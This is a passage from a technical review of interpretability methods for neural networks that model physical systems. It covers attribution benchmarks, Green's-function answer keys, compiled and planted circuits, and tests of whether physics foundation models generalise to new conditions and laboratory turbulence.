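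In a more realistic test with simulated optical fibres, it was unclear how many latent numbers the network should use. Lu and colleagues varied four properties of the fibre, and the network used three latent numbers. Two directions among them matched the speed of the pulse ($R^2$ of 0.966) and the rate at which it spreads out (0.863). The third direction matched nothing in the expected equation. Lu and colleagues changed it alone, watched how the predicted pulse responded, and traced it to an error in how they had prepared the data. The network had correctly found something that varied between runs, but the simulator's list of settings would not have shown it.

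Two theoretical papers explain when such recovery is possible. *Meta-iLaD* (2026) gives conditions, including enough variety among the runs, under which a method recovers hidden parameters up to their order, scale and origin, which would rule out the tilted axes. It also proves that surplus latent dimensions encode only noise under those conditions, which supports Lu and colleagues' decision to provide five. For systems subject to random disturbances, *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (2026) shows that recordings at two noise settings can fix the axes if the noise changes differently for each variable. With two variables, for example, doubling the noise in only one direction stretches a round cloud of states and so identifies that direction, whereas doubling it in both leaves the cloud round and its axes arbitrary. Most of the flow simulations described here contain no random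 noise, so researchers would have to vary something else.

### Gray-Scott data

The Gray-Scott system, with two chemicals and a few constants, looks like a natural next test for these methods. So far, the work described here has used its data mainly to train and score surrogate models. Ohana and colleagues say *The Well* focuses on surrogate modelling, and they use the Gray-Scott runs to compare four networks. Given four frames, the networks predicted the next with errors between 0.030 and 0.085, where predicting the average everywhere would score 1. These errors don't show whether a network has inferred the feed or kill rate. The studies that looked inside networks trained on *The Well* used shear flow, convection, active matter or astrophysical gas, not Gray-Scott.

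A Gray-Scott test could be fair to different coordinates. Suppose a method recovers the two concentrations in units of its own, so that $A = aA'$ and $B = bB'$. The equations become

$$\partial_t A' = \delta_A\Delta A' - b^2A'B'^2 + f\left(\tfrac1a - A'\right)$$

$$\partial_t B' = \delta_B\Delta B' + ab\,A'B'^2 - (f+k)B'$$

The reaction terms have new coefficients, but the removal rates $f$ and $f+k$ are unchanged. For the maze pattern, these rates are 0.029 and 0.086 in any units, so a researcher could score estimates of them directly.

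The choice of frames would matter more than it did for the spiral wave. If a pattern stops moving, an equation with no terms, under which nothing changes, fits every later frame perfectly, so the data must include the period when the pattern grows. A field of moving spots also needs far more than two latent variables. Since *The Well* stores both concentrations at every grid point, researchers could use these as the variables and search only for the equation. In *An Interpretable Convolutional Neural Network Framework for Fluid Dynamics*, Agyei-Baah, Rahman and Smith (2026) fix the variables in this way for simpler flows, where they can compare a network's three weights directly with those of a numerical solver.

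## Problems in which the correct explanation is known in advance

A recovered equation can match the simulator's exactly and still provide no information about the network that forecasts the fluid. To score an explanation of a network, researchers need a task designed so that the correct explanation is known in advance. Some make the output a sum, so that they can calculate how much each input contributed. Others choose a problem with only one correct set of weights, or write the network's mechanism themselves.

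### Outputs built as sums

Climate researchers use attribution maps to find out which parts of the ocean mattered for a forecast, but nobody knows what the correct map looks like for the real climate. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, replaced the climate with a formula:

$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_d(x_d)$$

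Here $x_i$ is the sea surface temperature at one point on a global grid, expressed as a difference from its seasonal average, and each function $C_i$ depends only on $x_i$. Since $C_i(0) = 0$, point $i$ contributes $C_i(x_i)$ relative to a baseline, which is a map where every temperature equals its seasonal average.

Mamalakis and colleagues generated a million random maps on a grid of 458 points, with the same correlations between points as observed temperatures. Each function $C_i$ was piecewise linear with five break points, and neighbouring points had similar functions. They trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps. On the remaining 100,000, it explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the output, compared with 65% for a linear regression. For each of these test maps, they compared the attribution map from each method with the true attribution map.

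| Method | Score for input $i$ | Average correlation with the true map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the output with respect to $x_i$ | About 0 |
| Smooth gradient | The same derivative, averaged over noisy copies of the input | About 0 |
| Input times gradient | $x_i$ times the derivative | About 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | Distance of $x_i$ from the baseline, times the average derivative on a straight path from the baseline to the input | About 0.8 |
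| Occlusion | Fall in the output when $x_i$ is set to zero | About 0.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), z rule | Share of the output, passed back layer by layer | About 0.8 |

The gradient did badly because it measures the slope of the response, whereas a contribution also depends on how far the temperature is from average. If the slope is 2 and the temperature is one unit below average, the gradient is 2 but the contribution is −2. Temperatures in the benchmark are below average as often as above it, so the gradient has the wrong sign about half the time. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the input, which is different from the input's contribution.

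LRP divides the output among the neurons one layer down, in proportion to the signal each sent up, and repeats this until it reaches the inputs. A popular variant, the α1β0 rule, counts only the positive signals. Every share has the same sign as the output, so this variant can't show that one region raised a forecast while another lowered it. For one test map with a positive output, it gave the whole Atlantic a positive score, although the Atlantic's true contribution was negative. Even when Mamalakis and colleagues ignored the signs, the correlation between its scores and the true contributions was only about 0.58.

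The best methods scored no higher than 0.8, for a less obvious reason. When a function is a sum, occlusion is exact because setting $x_i$ to zero removes $C_i(x_i)$ and leaves the other terms unchanged. Integrated gradients is also exact, apart from rounding. Both methods would therefore have scored 1 if the network had computed $F$. They scored lower because the network evidently differs from $F$ by more than its 99% figure suggests.

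For example, suppose the true output is $x_1 + x_2$, and the two points are neighbours whose temperatures have a correlation of 0.98. A network that computes $2x_1$ instead explains 99% of the variance. The true map splits the credit between the two points, but a correct explanation of this network gives it all to the first, so it would score lower when compared with the true map. The linear regression fitted the data much less well, and its input-times-gradient maps had an average correlation of only about 0.55 with the true map. Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that some gap between network and formula will always remain, which is why they used so much data. They also mention that the temperatures could be generated independently of each other, which would prevent a network from swapping one point for its neighbour, though the maps would no longer look like an ocean.

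### Square and circular frames

The ranking of methods changed when the same group tested them on a convolutional network. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) generated 65 × 65 pixel images containing square and circular frames, and trained a network to decide which shape covered more pixels. The network classified slightly more than 99% of the test images correctly. In the expected explanation, every pixel of a square frame counts towards "squares" and every pixel of a circular frame counts against it. The table gives approximate correlations between the methods' explanations and the expected one in the examples the paper discusses.

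| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LRP, z rule in the last layers and α1β0 rule in the convolutional layers | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| The same, with scores spread evenly in the lowest layers | 0.7 |
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients, Deep SHAP | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 |
| LRP, α1β0 rule throughout | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values, explained below, and PatternAttribution tries to separate the informative part of an input from the distracting part. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the gradient-based methods partly to noise in the gradient, which grows with the number of layers. They found the same noise in a network almost twice as deep, trained to count atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) in simulated weather, where the gradient-based maps were too noisy to read. That task has no correct map to score them against.

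The expected map is harder to justify here than in the first benchmark. Whether a pixel belongs to a square or a circle depends on the pixels around it, so the output is no longer a sum of functions of one pixel each, and the task doesn't define how much half a frame contributes. A network might also estimate a frame's area from its outline or its corners. An explanation that picked out only the corners could then describe the network correctly but score poorly. The expected map gives all the pixels of a frame the same weight, which favours methods that produce smooth maps, such as the winning version of LRP.

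Mamalakis and colleagues also ran a second test, which did not require an expected map. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that frames had the value 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel the change, so its predictions stayed exactly the same. Yet input times gradient and most versions of LRP now gave the body of every frame a score of zero, because they multiply by the input value. Changing units could have the same effect. Input times gradient always gives a grid point at 0 °C a score of zero, but usually gives it a nonzero score when the same temperature is entered as 273.15 K.

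The integrated gradients attributions also changed, but only because Mamalakis and colleagues kept an all-zero image as the baseline. If they had shifted the baseline along with the image, the attributions would have stayed the same. An attribution score is always relative to some baseline, so two methods with different baselines can disagree without either being wrong.

### Why products have no single correct split

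Fluid equations are not sums of functions of one variable. Advection multiplies velocity by the gradient of whatever the flow carries, and the Gray-Scott reaction proceeds at the rate $AB^2$. Writing $x_1$ for A and $x_2$ for B, the reaction rate is

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$$

The rate is 1 when $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and 0 at a baseline of zero for both chemicals. How much of the increase is due to each chemical?

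Shapley values, which come from game theory, are computed by switching the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, recording how much the output rises at each step, and averaging each input's contribution over every possible order. Switching on A first changes nothing because B is still zero, so B gets all the credit when it is switched on. The reverse order gives A all the credit, so each input averages ½.

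Integrated gradients raises both inputs together, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ through the points $(t,t)$. The derivatives along the way are $x_2^2 = t^2$ and $2x_1x_2 = 2t^2$, so the scores are

$$\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \tfrac13, \qquad \int_0^1 2t^2\,dt = \tfrac23$$

Input times gradient uses only the derivatives at the end point, and occlusion removes one input at a time.

| Method | Score for A | Score for B | Total |
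|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Input times gradient | 1 | 2 | 3 |

For a perfect network, Shapley values, integrated gradients and occlusion would all give the same answer on the additive benchmark, but three different answers for the product $AB^2$. Shapley values treat $B^2$ as one factor, while integrated gradients in effect counts three factors, A, B and B, and gives each a third of the credit. Either division is defensible. Integrated gradients matches the chemistry, in which one molecule of A reacts with two of B, but nothing in chemistry requires credit to be divided by counting molecules.

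The choice of baseline matters just as much. Without any B, the Gray-Scott system stays at $A = 1$, $B = 0$, so this state is a natural baseline. A hasn't changed relative to it, so Shapley values, integrated gradients and occlusion all assign 0 to A and the full 1 to B. The methods agree only because this baseline limits the question to the effect of adding B.

A simulator therefore can't supply a correct attribution map for most flows, even though it has the exact equation. It can still be used to check the more modest claims that attributions depend on. For example, occlusion's scores correctly show that removing either chemical would stop the reaction. The scores add up to 2, which is a problem only if someone reads them as shares of the output.

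Correlated inputs require another choice of convention. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, released artificial datasets with known probability distributions, so Shapley values can be calculated exactly. The calculation hides some inputs and fills in substitute values. Suppose a network outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but the two are always equal, as the temperatures at neighbouring grid points nearly are. Both are 1 today and average 0. If the calculation replaces a hidden input with its overall average, $x_1$ gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. If it fills in the value implied by the visible input, each gets ½, because $x_2$ alone is enough to predict the output. Liu and colleagues recommend the first convention for explaining a model and the second for explaining the data. Using the second to explain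 this network would lead to the false conclusion that it relies on $x_2$.

O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* that attribution would fall short even if the methods agreed, because it gives only "statistical understanding", meaning knowledge of how outputs depend on inputs. Builders of traditional climate models can often trace an error to one component, such as the treatment of clouds, and O'Loughlin and colleagues want researchers to be able to do the same with neural networks. They also cite a survey in which 84% of the practitioners interviewed had run into methods that disagreed. In 86% of responses to a related online study, people either settled such disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

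This limit is inherent in the additive benchmark, because two networks that compute the same function have the same true contributions, even if their internal computations differ.

### The Green's function as an answer key for weights

For some linear equations, researchers can work out what the weights themselves should be. Take a string stretched between two fixed ends, with $f(x)$ the load at each point and $u(x)$ how far the string sags. In suitable units,

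$$-u''(x) = f(x), \qquad u(0) = u(1) = 0$$

A push at a single point $s$ pulls the string into a triangle with its corner at $s$. The formula for that triangle is the Green's function:

$$G(x,s) = \min(x,s)\,\big(1 - \max(x,s)\big)$$

Any load is a combination of pushes, and because the equation is linear, the sags simply add up. On a grid with three interior points, at ¼, ½ and ¾, the whole solution is a matrix multiplication:

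$$u = A f, \qquad A = \frac{1}{64}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 1\\ 2 & 4 & 2\\ 1 & 2 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

For instance, the second entry in the first row is $G(\tfrac14,\tfrac12) = \tfrac18$ times the grid spacing of ¼, which is 2/64. A one-layer linear network computes $\hat u = Wf$. If its training loads are varied enough, only $W = A$ gives zero error, so the weights are identifiable and the researcher knows all nine in advance. Researchers have no such list of weights for networks trained on data from a flow simulator.

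Inverting the matrix gives the equation back:

$$A^{-1} = 16\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0\\ -1 & 2 & -1\\ 0 & -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the inverse of the trained weights compares a point with its neighbours, which is the standard way to approximate $-u''$ on a grid. A researcher who didn't know the equation could in principle recover it from these rows.

*Interpretability and Generalization Bounds for Learning Spatial Physics* (2025) extends the idea to networks whose weights are harder to read. Its method gives the trained network a load of 1 at one grid point and 0 everywhere else, and records the output. In the three-point example, the load $(1,0,0)$ should produce $(3,2,1)/64$, the first column of $A$, and the loads $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ should produce the other two columns. For a one-layer linear network, this is the same as reading the weights.

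The procedure recovers less from other networks. If a linear network has two layers, the procedure recovers the product of their matrices but not the individual matrices, because doubling every weight in the first layer and halving every weight in the second leaves the product unchanged. If the network is nonlinear, its response to $(1,1,0)$ need not be the sum of its responses to $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, so the extracted matrix describes only the loads that the researcher tried.

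### Training data that leave the weights open

The weights match the Green's function only if the training loads vary enough. Suppose every training load is uniform, $f = c\,(1,1,1)$. The correct sag is $c\,(6,8,6)/64$, and any matrix whose rows add up to 6/64, 8/64 and 6/64 produces it. Gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero arrives at

$$W = \frac{1}{64}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 2\\ \tfrac83 & \tfrac83 & \tfrac83\\ 2 & 2 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

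This network makes no errors on uniform loads, but it predicts the same sag for a single push wherever the push lands. For a push at the left, it predicts $(2, 2.67, 2)/64$, while the correct sag is $(3,2,1)/64$. Adding more uniform loads would not change this.

A theorem in *Interpretability and Generalization Bounds for Learning Spatial Physics* gives the general result. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular directions, each of length one, that together span all the training loads, and let $W^0$ be the weights before training. Under simplifying assumptions, gradient descent converges to

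$$W^* = A\,UU^\top + W^0\,(I - UU^\top)$$

The first term is correct for any combination of the training loads. The second is left over from the random starting weights, because gradient descent changes $W$ only along directions that occur in the training data. In the example, training changes $W$ along one direction, $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$, and leaves it unchanged along the two perpendicular directions.

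The experiments broadly follow this pattern. They used linear networks trained on sets of 10,000 loads, made from polynomials, sines or cosines with a limited number of terms, or from piecewise-linear functions. With few terms, the network had a low training error, but its weights looked nothing like the Green's function. The Green's function's triangles appeared in the weights as the number of terms grew. Inverting the weights recovered the local pattern of neighbours only after training on the piecewise-linear loads, presumably because these can vary almost freely from one grid point to the next. Adding measurement noise raised the lowest achievable error but didn't remove the divide between loads the network could handle and loads it couldn't.

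Including the equation in the training loss didn't remove the problem either. One network, a physics-informed DeepONet, was trained with a penalty for outputs that violated $-u'' = f$. The penalty applied only to the loads in the training set, so it gave no information about other kinds of load.

The nonlinear networks gave mixed results. After training on piecewise-linear loads, a multilayer perceptron and an ordinary DeepONet produced roughly the expected triangles in response to single pushes. A Fourier neural operator produced only faint triangles, and only after training on one set of cosines. These comparisons were made by eye, using heat maps. The perceptron also generalised poorly from each family of loads to the others, so a recognisable triangle does not guarantee accurate predictions.

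These results complicate the scoring of interpretability methods. If a method extracted the matrix of identical columns from the network trained on uniform loads, it would have described that network perfectly, but a researcher who compared the matrix with $A$ would score the method as wrong. The spiral wave in the previous section posed a similar problem, since linear and nonlinear oscillators fitted the single run equally well. Before using a Green's function as the correct answer, a researcher has to check that the training data determine the weights. An easy way to check is to test the network on a different family of loads, as the paper recommends for any model that learns physics.

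The approach doesn't extend easily to turbulence. The theorem covers linear equations, and the experiments cover the string equation, its two-dimensional version and the equation for a bending beam. The Navier-Stokes equations are nonlinear because the velocity carries itself along, so the response to two pushes is not the sum of the responses to each, and no single matrix gives the solution.

### Compiled and planted circuits

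Researchers can also write the mechanism first and then build it into a network. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. One such program computes, at each position in a sequence, the fraction of symbols so far that are an "x". It marks every x with a 1 and every other symbol with a 0, then averages the marks up to that position. In the compiled network, one component does the marking and another does the averaging, and the researcher knows which is which, information that a flow simulator does not provide about a network's components.

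However, compiled networks are unusual. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each feature has its own direction in the activations, whereas trained networks often seem to pack several features into overlapping directions. A method could do well on compiled networks by exploiting the zeros. *Tracr* lists realism among its limitations and says that compiling a full language model will probably never be possible.

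Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to keep the known mechanism but give it more natural weights. They trained new transformers to imitate compiled ones, inside as well as out. The collection has 86 networks, of which 85 follow Tracr programs. The last follows a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers had proposed for a language task. (A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one computation.)

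The training relies on swapping intermediate values between inputs. For example, the program that counts x's gives the base input "a x b b" the marks 0, 1, 0, 0 and outputs ¼. A second input, "x x b x", has the marks 1, 1, 0, 1. If the researcher runs the program on the base input but replaces its marks with those of the second, the program outputs ¾. The researcher makes the same swap in the network by replacing the activations of the component that is supposed to hold the marks with those from the second input. Training penalises the network if its output does not also change to ¾.

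Gupta and colleagues found that this is not enough by itself, because networks trained only on such swaps often used components outside the intended circuit. They therefore added a second penalty for any change in the answer when the activations of a component outside the circuit are swapped. They trained their 16 main networks until every swap in a validation set gave the right result. When they instead replaced activations with their averages, only the circuit's components affected the answer, but when they used zeros, some other components did too. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the planted circuits are not entirely accurate, though many researchers regard replacement with zeros as an unreliable test.

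They used the 16 networks to compare methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. Subnetwork probing learns which components it can switch off, and edge attribution patching estimates each connection's importance from gradients. An earlier comparison, on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. On these networks, whose true circuits were known, ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). Basic edge attribution patching did poorly, but a version that averages gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does, did about as well as ACDC.

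### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

An older study, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), applied standard methods for studying brains to a machine designed for other purposes, the MOS 6502 chip. The Apple I used this chip, and Atari's first popular game console used a nearly identical version. Other researchers had photographed the chip, mapped its 3,510 transistors and built a simulator that reproduces the state of every transistor while the chip runs a game. Textbooks also explain what the transistors are for, from single logic gates up to the unit that does arithmetic. The record of a simulated fluid likewise contains the fluid's state, but no textbook explains what the parts of a network trained on that fluid are for.

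Jonas and Kording first removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of 1,565 others made no difference. That leaves at most 385 that mattered for some games and not others, including a few that only *Donkey Kong* needed. These belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which one game used during start-up and another did not, so it would be a mistake to call them *Donkey Kong* transistors. Removing transistors correctly identified which ones each game needed to start, but not what they do.

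Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for cells that respond to light. Several showed a strong, clean relationship, but none of the five they illustrate is directly connected with brightness. They suspect the relationship came from differences between stages of the game. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder feature whose activity follows enstrophy over a simulation run could have no direct connection with enstrophy.

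Another method, non-negative matrix factorisation, summarised the activity of all the transistors as a mixture of six patterns. Jonas and Kording compared these with 25 known signals. Some of the patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. The method found these important signals without labels, but someone who learned from them that the chip has a clock and uses memory would still know little about how it computes.

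Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps predict another, was partly right about information flow in the chip. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which stores the results of arithmetic, but in *Pitfall* it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Jonas and Kording tested what they call the naïve use of these methods, and some of the failures were due as much to the experiment as to the methods. They recorded only the start of each game, when the chip does many things at once. They think the removals would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as one addition. Such isolation is easy in a flow simulator, though a network given a simple input may still do many things at once.

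### Whether planted mechanisms resemble learned ones

One objection applies to all three tests: the mechanisms that arise in ordinary training may be messier, with overlapping features and several parts doing the same work. People designed the chip and the compiled programs, and the networks of Gupta and colleagues were trained with penalties that ordinary training doesn't use. A method could therefore succeed on planted mechanisms and fail on learned ones, or the reverse. Researchers seem unable to avoid this problem by training a network normally, because they then wouldn't know its mechanism.

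Gupta and colleagues reply in two ways. First, they measured how realistic their networks are. In one example, their network's weights are distributed much more like an ordinary network's than a compiled network's weights are. They also ran ACDC on 11 tasks and removed the components it left out of the circuit. After the removal, their networks' accuracy correlated more closely with that of ordinary networks than compiled networks' accuracy did. This is useful evidence, but similar weights don't imply similar mechanisms, and the ordinary networks had been trained on the same small tasks.

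Their second reply is that the benchmark sets a minimum standard. Each network is small and carries out only one task, so a method that can't find its circuit shouldn't be trusted on a large language model. Jonas and Kording defend their use of the microprocessor in much the same way. The chip has one type of transistor and no randomness, and its activity is fully recorded, so they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

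The argument is sound if the planted system is easier in every respect that matters to the method, but InterpBench's networks may be harder in one respect. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they trained the networks until every swap succeeded. This could explain why basic edge attribution patching and subnetwork probing, which both depend on gradients, did poorly. If so, these methods might do better on ordinary networks. A researcher could check by measuring gradients in ordinary networks trained on the same tasks.

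The objection largely does not apply to the string equation, because the network learns the Green's function through ordinary training instead of having it built in. One can prove that no other weights would work if the loads are sufficiently varied. However, this guarantee covers only a network with a single linear layer, and adding a second layer means the individual weights are no longer uniquely determined.

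## Whether results on simulated systems carry over

A test on one simulated flow gives evidence about one network under one range of conditions. Researchers usually want to extend the finding, perhaps to the same equations under new conditions, to measured flows such as the atmosphere, or to networks trained on language or images. Each extension needs its own evidence.

### New conditions in the same simulator

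A physical law applies to every state of a system, so a network that has learned one should still forecast well when conditions change. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with five foundation models, networks pretrained on many systems so that users can adapt them to new ones. They simulated eight equations, including Gray-Scott, the wave equation and the equations for decaying two-dimensional turbulence. Each network received five frames and predicted the next ten.

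The benchmark varies the complexity of the starting field, such as the number of blobs of chemical, and the time between frames, at five levels each. Chu and colleagues changed the time between frames by keeping every frame, every second frame and so on up to every fifth. The networks trained on only three of the 25 combinations, those with both variables at level 2, 3 or 4. With several network sizes, training mixtures and forecast lengths, the benchmark contains 60,000 measurements.

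The table gives results for the evenly balanced training mixture. An error of 0.1 is a tenth the size of the true field. Chu and colleagues calculated the last column by dividing each network's error on each equation by its own error under the training conditions, then averaging the ratios.

| Test conditions | Average error | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.225 | 1.00 |
| New combinations of familiar levels | 0.282 | 2.57 |
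| New complexity of the starting field | 0.287 | 2.55 |
| New time between frames | 0.428 | 4.75 |
| Both new | 0.419 | 4.75 |

New frame spacings nearly doubled the average error, but the average ratio of new to original error was 4.75. The ratio is higher because it is most sensitive where the original error was small. An error that rises from 0.01 to 0.08 grows eightfold but barely changes the average error. The median ratio was 1.9, so the typical increase was moderate, though errors on the wave equation rose about ninefold.

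Pretraining and larger networks, the usual remedies, did not always improve forecasts. Pretraining made forecasts worse in 15 of the 40 pairings of network design and equation, and larger pretrained networks did worse than the smallest in a quarter of comparisons.

The benchmark keeps the constants in each equation fixed, apart from the scale of the forcing in one driven flow. For example, all the Gray-Scott runs have a feed rate of 0.044 and a kill rate of 0.06. The results therefore don't show how the networks would perform with a new viscosity or feed rate. Changing the frame spacing changes how often the network receives a snapshot of the flow, but not the flow itself.

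### Forecast failures and claims about laws

The wave equation shows why such failures matter for interpretability. If $\tau$ is the time between frames, the height $h$ of a single wave with frequency $\Omega$ obeys

$$h(t+\tau) = 2\cos(\Omega\tau)\,h(t) - h(t-\tau)$$

For the longest wave in the benchmark's box, the multiplier $2\cos(\Omega\tau)$ is 1.984, 1.965 and 1.937 at the three training spacings. A network could store these three numbers, choose among them by how much its input frames differ, and forecast this wave perfectly at every training spacing. If it received only every fifth frame, the correct multiplier would be 1.902, but the nearest stored value is 1.937. Using that value would put its forecast about 36° behind the true wave after ten predicted frames.

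This network contains three correct values of the multiplier but no rule that connects them. A researcher who studied it only at the training spacings might find the multiplier with a probe, change it, see the forecast wave speed up or slow down as the physics requires, and wrongly conclude that the network contains the wave equation.

A bad forecast doesn't prove that the network lacks a general rule, however. The network might have a general rule but apply it with the wrong frame spacing. To check, the researcher could fit a probe for the spacing at the training values and apply it where the forecasts fail. If the probe's output is still correct, the fault probably lies in how the network uses the spacing. If the output stays near the largest training value, the network may not represent the new spacing, although the probe itself could also have failed to extrapolate. Chu and colleagues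 did not examine the networks' internals, but they propose a related next step, testing whether a network can infer the governing regime from a few frames.

### Influence between examples

*Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues, 2025) looked for a shared rule without changing the physics or the range of conditions. The team trained a convolutional network with about 13 million weights and a transformer with about 5 million to forecast a gas with no viscosity. The data included 5,000 runs from each of three classes of initial condition. The equations are the same at every time step and for every class, so if a network uses one rule throughout, a weight change that corrects its forecast at step 3 should also affect its forecast at step 12.

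Influence functions estimate such effects without retraining the network. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the error on example $i$, meaning the list of how fast that error changes with each weight. The influence between examples $i$ and $j$ is then

$$I_{ij} = g_i^\top\left(\lambda I + J^\top J\right)^{-1} g_j$$

where $J$ records how each prediction depends on each weight and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The matrix in the middle discounts weight changes that would alter many predictions at once.

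For both networks, influence fell quickly as the time between two examples grew, and examples from different classes had almost no influence on each other. The result was similar when Amarel and colleagues replaced the forecasting error with the error in total mass. They conclude that the networks used different weights for different times and classes rather than learning a single governing law.

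One difficulty is that the gradients come from the network's remaining errors. Once the network has learned what all the examples have in common, those errors may be specific to each example, with little overlap between their gradients. Amarel and colleagues partly address this by reporting the same pattern throughout training.

The formula may cause a more serious problem. If a network has many spare weights, one of its predictions can be changed without affecting the others, so its influence between examples can be close to zero even if it uses one rule everywhere. Amarel and colleagues measured influence in batches of three runs, which contain about 2.9 million predicted numbers, fewer than the number of weights in either network. If $J$ covered only one such batch, low influence would be weak evidence of separate rules. Amarel and colleagues could test the measure on a network that must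 use the same rule at every time step, such as a solver with a few adjustable weights and many unused ones.

### Laboratory turbulence

Moving from a simulator to a laboratory changes the physics in ways nobody has fully recorded. Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence*, studied the Rayleigh-Taylor instability, which occurs when a heavy fluid lies on top of a lighter one. Fingers of each fluid push into the other, and a mixed layer forms between them. Its thickness $h$ eventually grows according to

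$$\left(\frac{dh}{dt}\right)^2 = 8\,\alpha A g\,h$$

where $A$ measures the difference in density, $g$ is gravity and $\alpha$ is the growth coefficient. Most experiments give an $\alpha$ of 0.06 to 0.07, but idealised simulations give 0.02 to 0.03. A leading explanation is that experiments begin with larger disturbances. In the apparatus used here, pulling out the barrier between the fluids stirs them on a large scale, whereas the simulations begin with fine ripples.

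Mukhopadhyay and colleagues pretrained a version of Walrus without any Rayleigh-Taylor data and then fine-tuned it on ten two-dimensional slices of one simulation. They gave it the first two frames of laboratory recordings, and it forecast the rest. The forecast early growth was wrong, but $\alpha$ later rose into the experimental range, near 0.07. When the same network started from simulated frames, $\alpha$ settled near 0.02. Versions that received one or three laboratory frames also gave a higher $\alpha$ than the simulations.

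This is a striking result from only six laboratory slices, three of which served as the test set. But Mukhopadhyay and colleagues claim agreement only for the late growth coefficient, which is a lenient measure. The equation above has the solution $h = 2\alpha A g\,(t-t_0)^2$, where $t_0$ depends on how the flow began. Two layers with the same $\alpha$ but $t_0$ values of 0 and 10 would differ in thickness by a factor of 2.25 at time 30. A forecast could also put every plume in the wrong place and still have the right $\alpha$. The networks that Chu and colleagues tested had to match the field point by point, so the two studies' results are compatible.

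Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest, based on Walrus's forecasts, that it has learned how late growth depends on the initial disturbance. They acknowledge that how Walrus represents the flow is still unknown. It could make these forecasts without an internal value for the growth coefficient $\alpha$. A numerical solver also produces faster growth from larger disturbances, but it only moves fluid between grid cells and has no variable for $\alpha$. Failing to find $\alpha$ in Walrus with a probe would therefore not contradict the laboratory result. If a probe did find it, that finding would need the same controls as any other probing result.

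They also considered whether any smooth forecaster would have drifted to the laboratory value. They reject this because Walrus became unstable on the same frames without the fine-tuning. But an unstable network isn't a smooth forecaster, so the comparison doesn't rule out that explanation. Filtering the large-scale disturbances out of the laboratory frames would be more informative. If those disturbances cause the faster growth, $\alpha$ should fall towards 0.02.

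In a separate test, a three-dimensional version of the network received a flow whose background density resisted mixing, a condition absent from its fine-tuning data. It correctly predicted that the mixed layer would grow more slowly, but it predicted less slowing than the reference simulation showed.

Laboratory data also provide fewer labels for a probe. The recordings show one plane of a three-dimensional flow, so a researcher can calculate only one of the three components of vorticity, and not the full enstrophy. A probe fitted on simulations would still give a value for the enstrophy of a laboratory flow, but there would be no measured value to compare it with.

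### A weather model

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, faced a similar shortage of labels with GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast learned from a reanalysis, which estimates past states of the atmosphere by combining observations with a physical model.

Researchers trained a Top-K autoencoder with 4,096 features on the eighth of GraphCast's 16 processing layers and compared each feature with maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones. The best feature had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect match scores 1. Some of the mismatch could come from human labeling errors, which don't affect vorticity labels calculated from a simulation.

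MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights, a control that the shear-flow and cylinder studies described earlier lacked. The random network's features also had daily and seasonal cycles, so the cycles alone are not evidence of learning. The most active features in the trained network appeared much more closely related to weather, while those in the random network mostly marked fixed regions of the globe. This comparison was qualitative, and a cyclone score for the random network would make it more precise.

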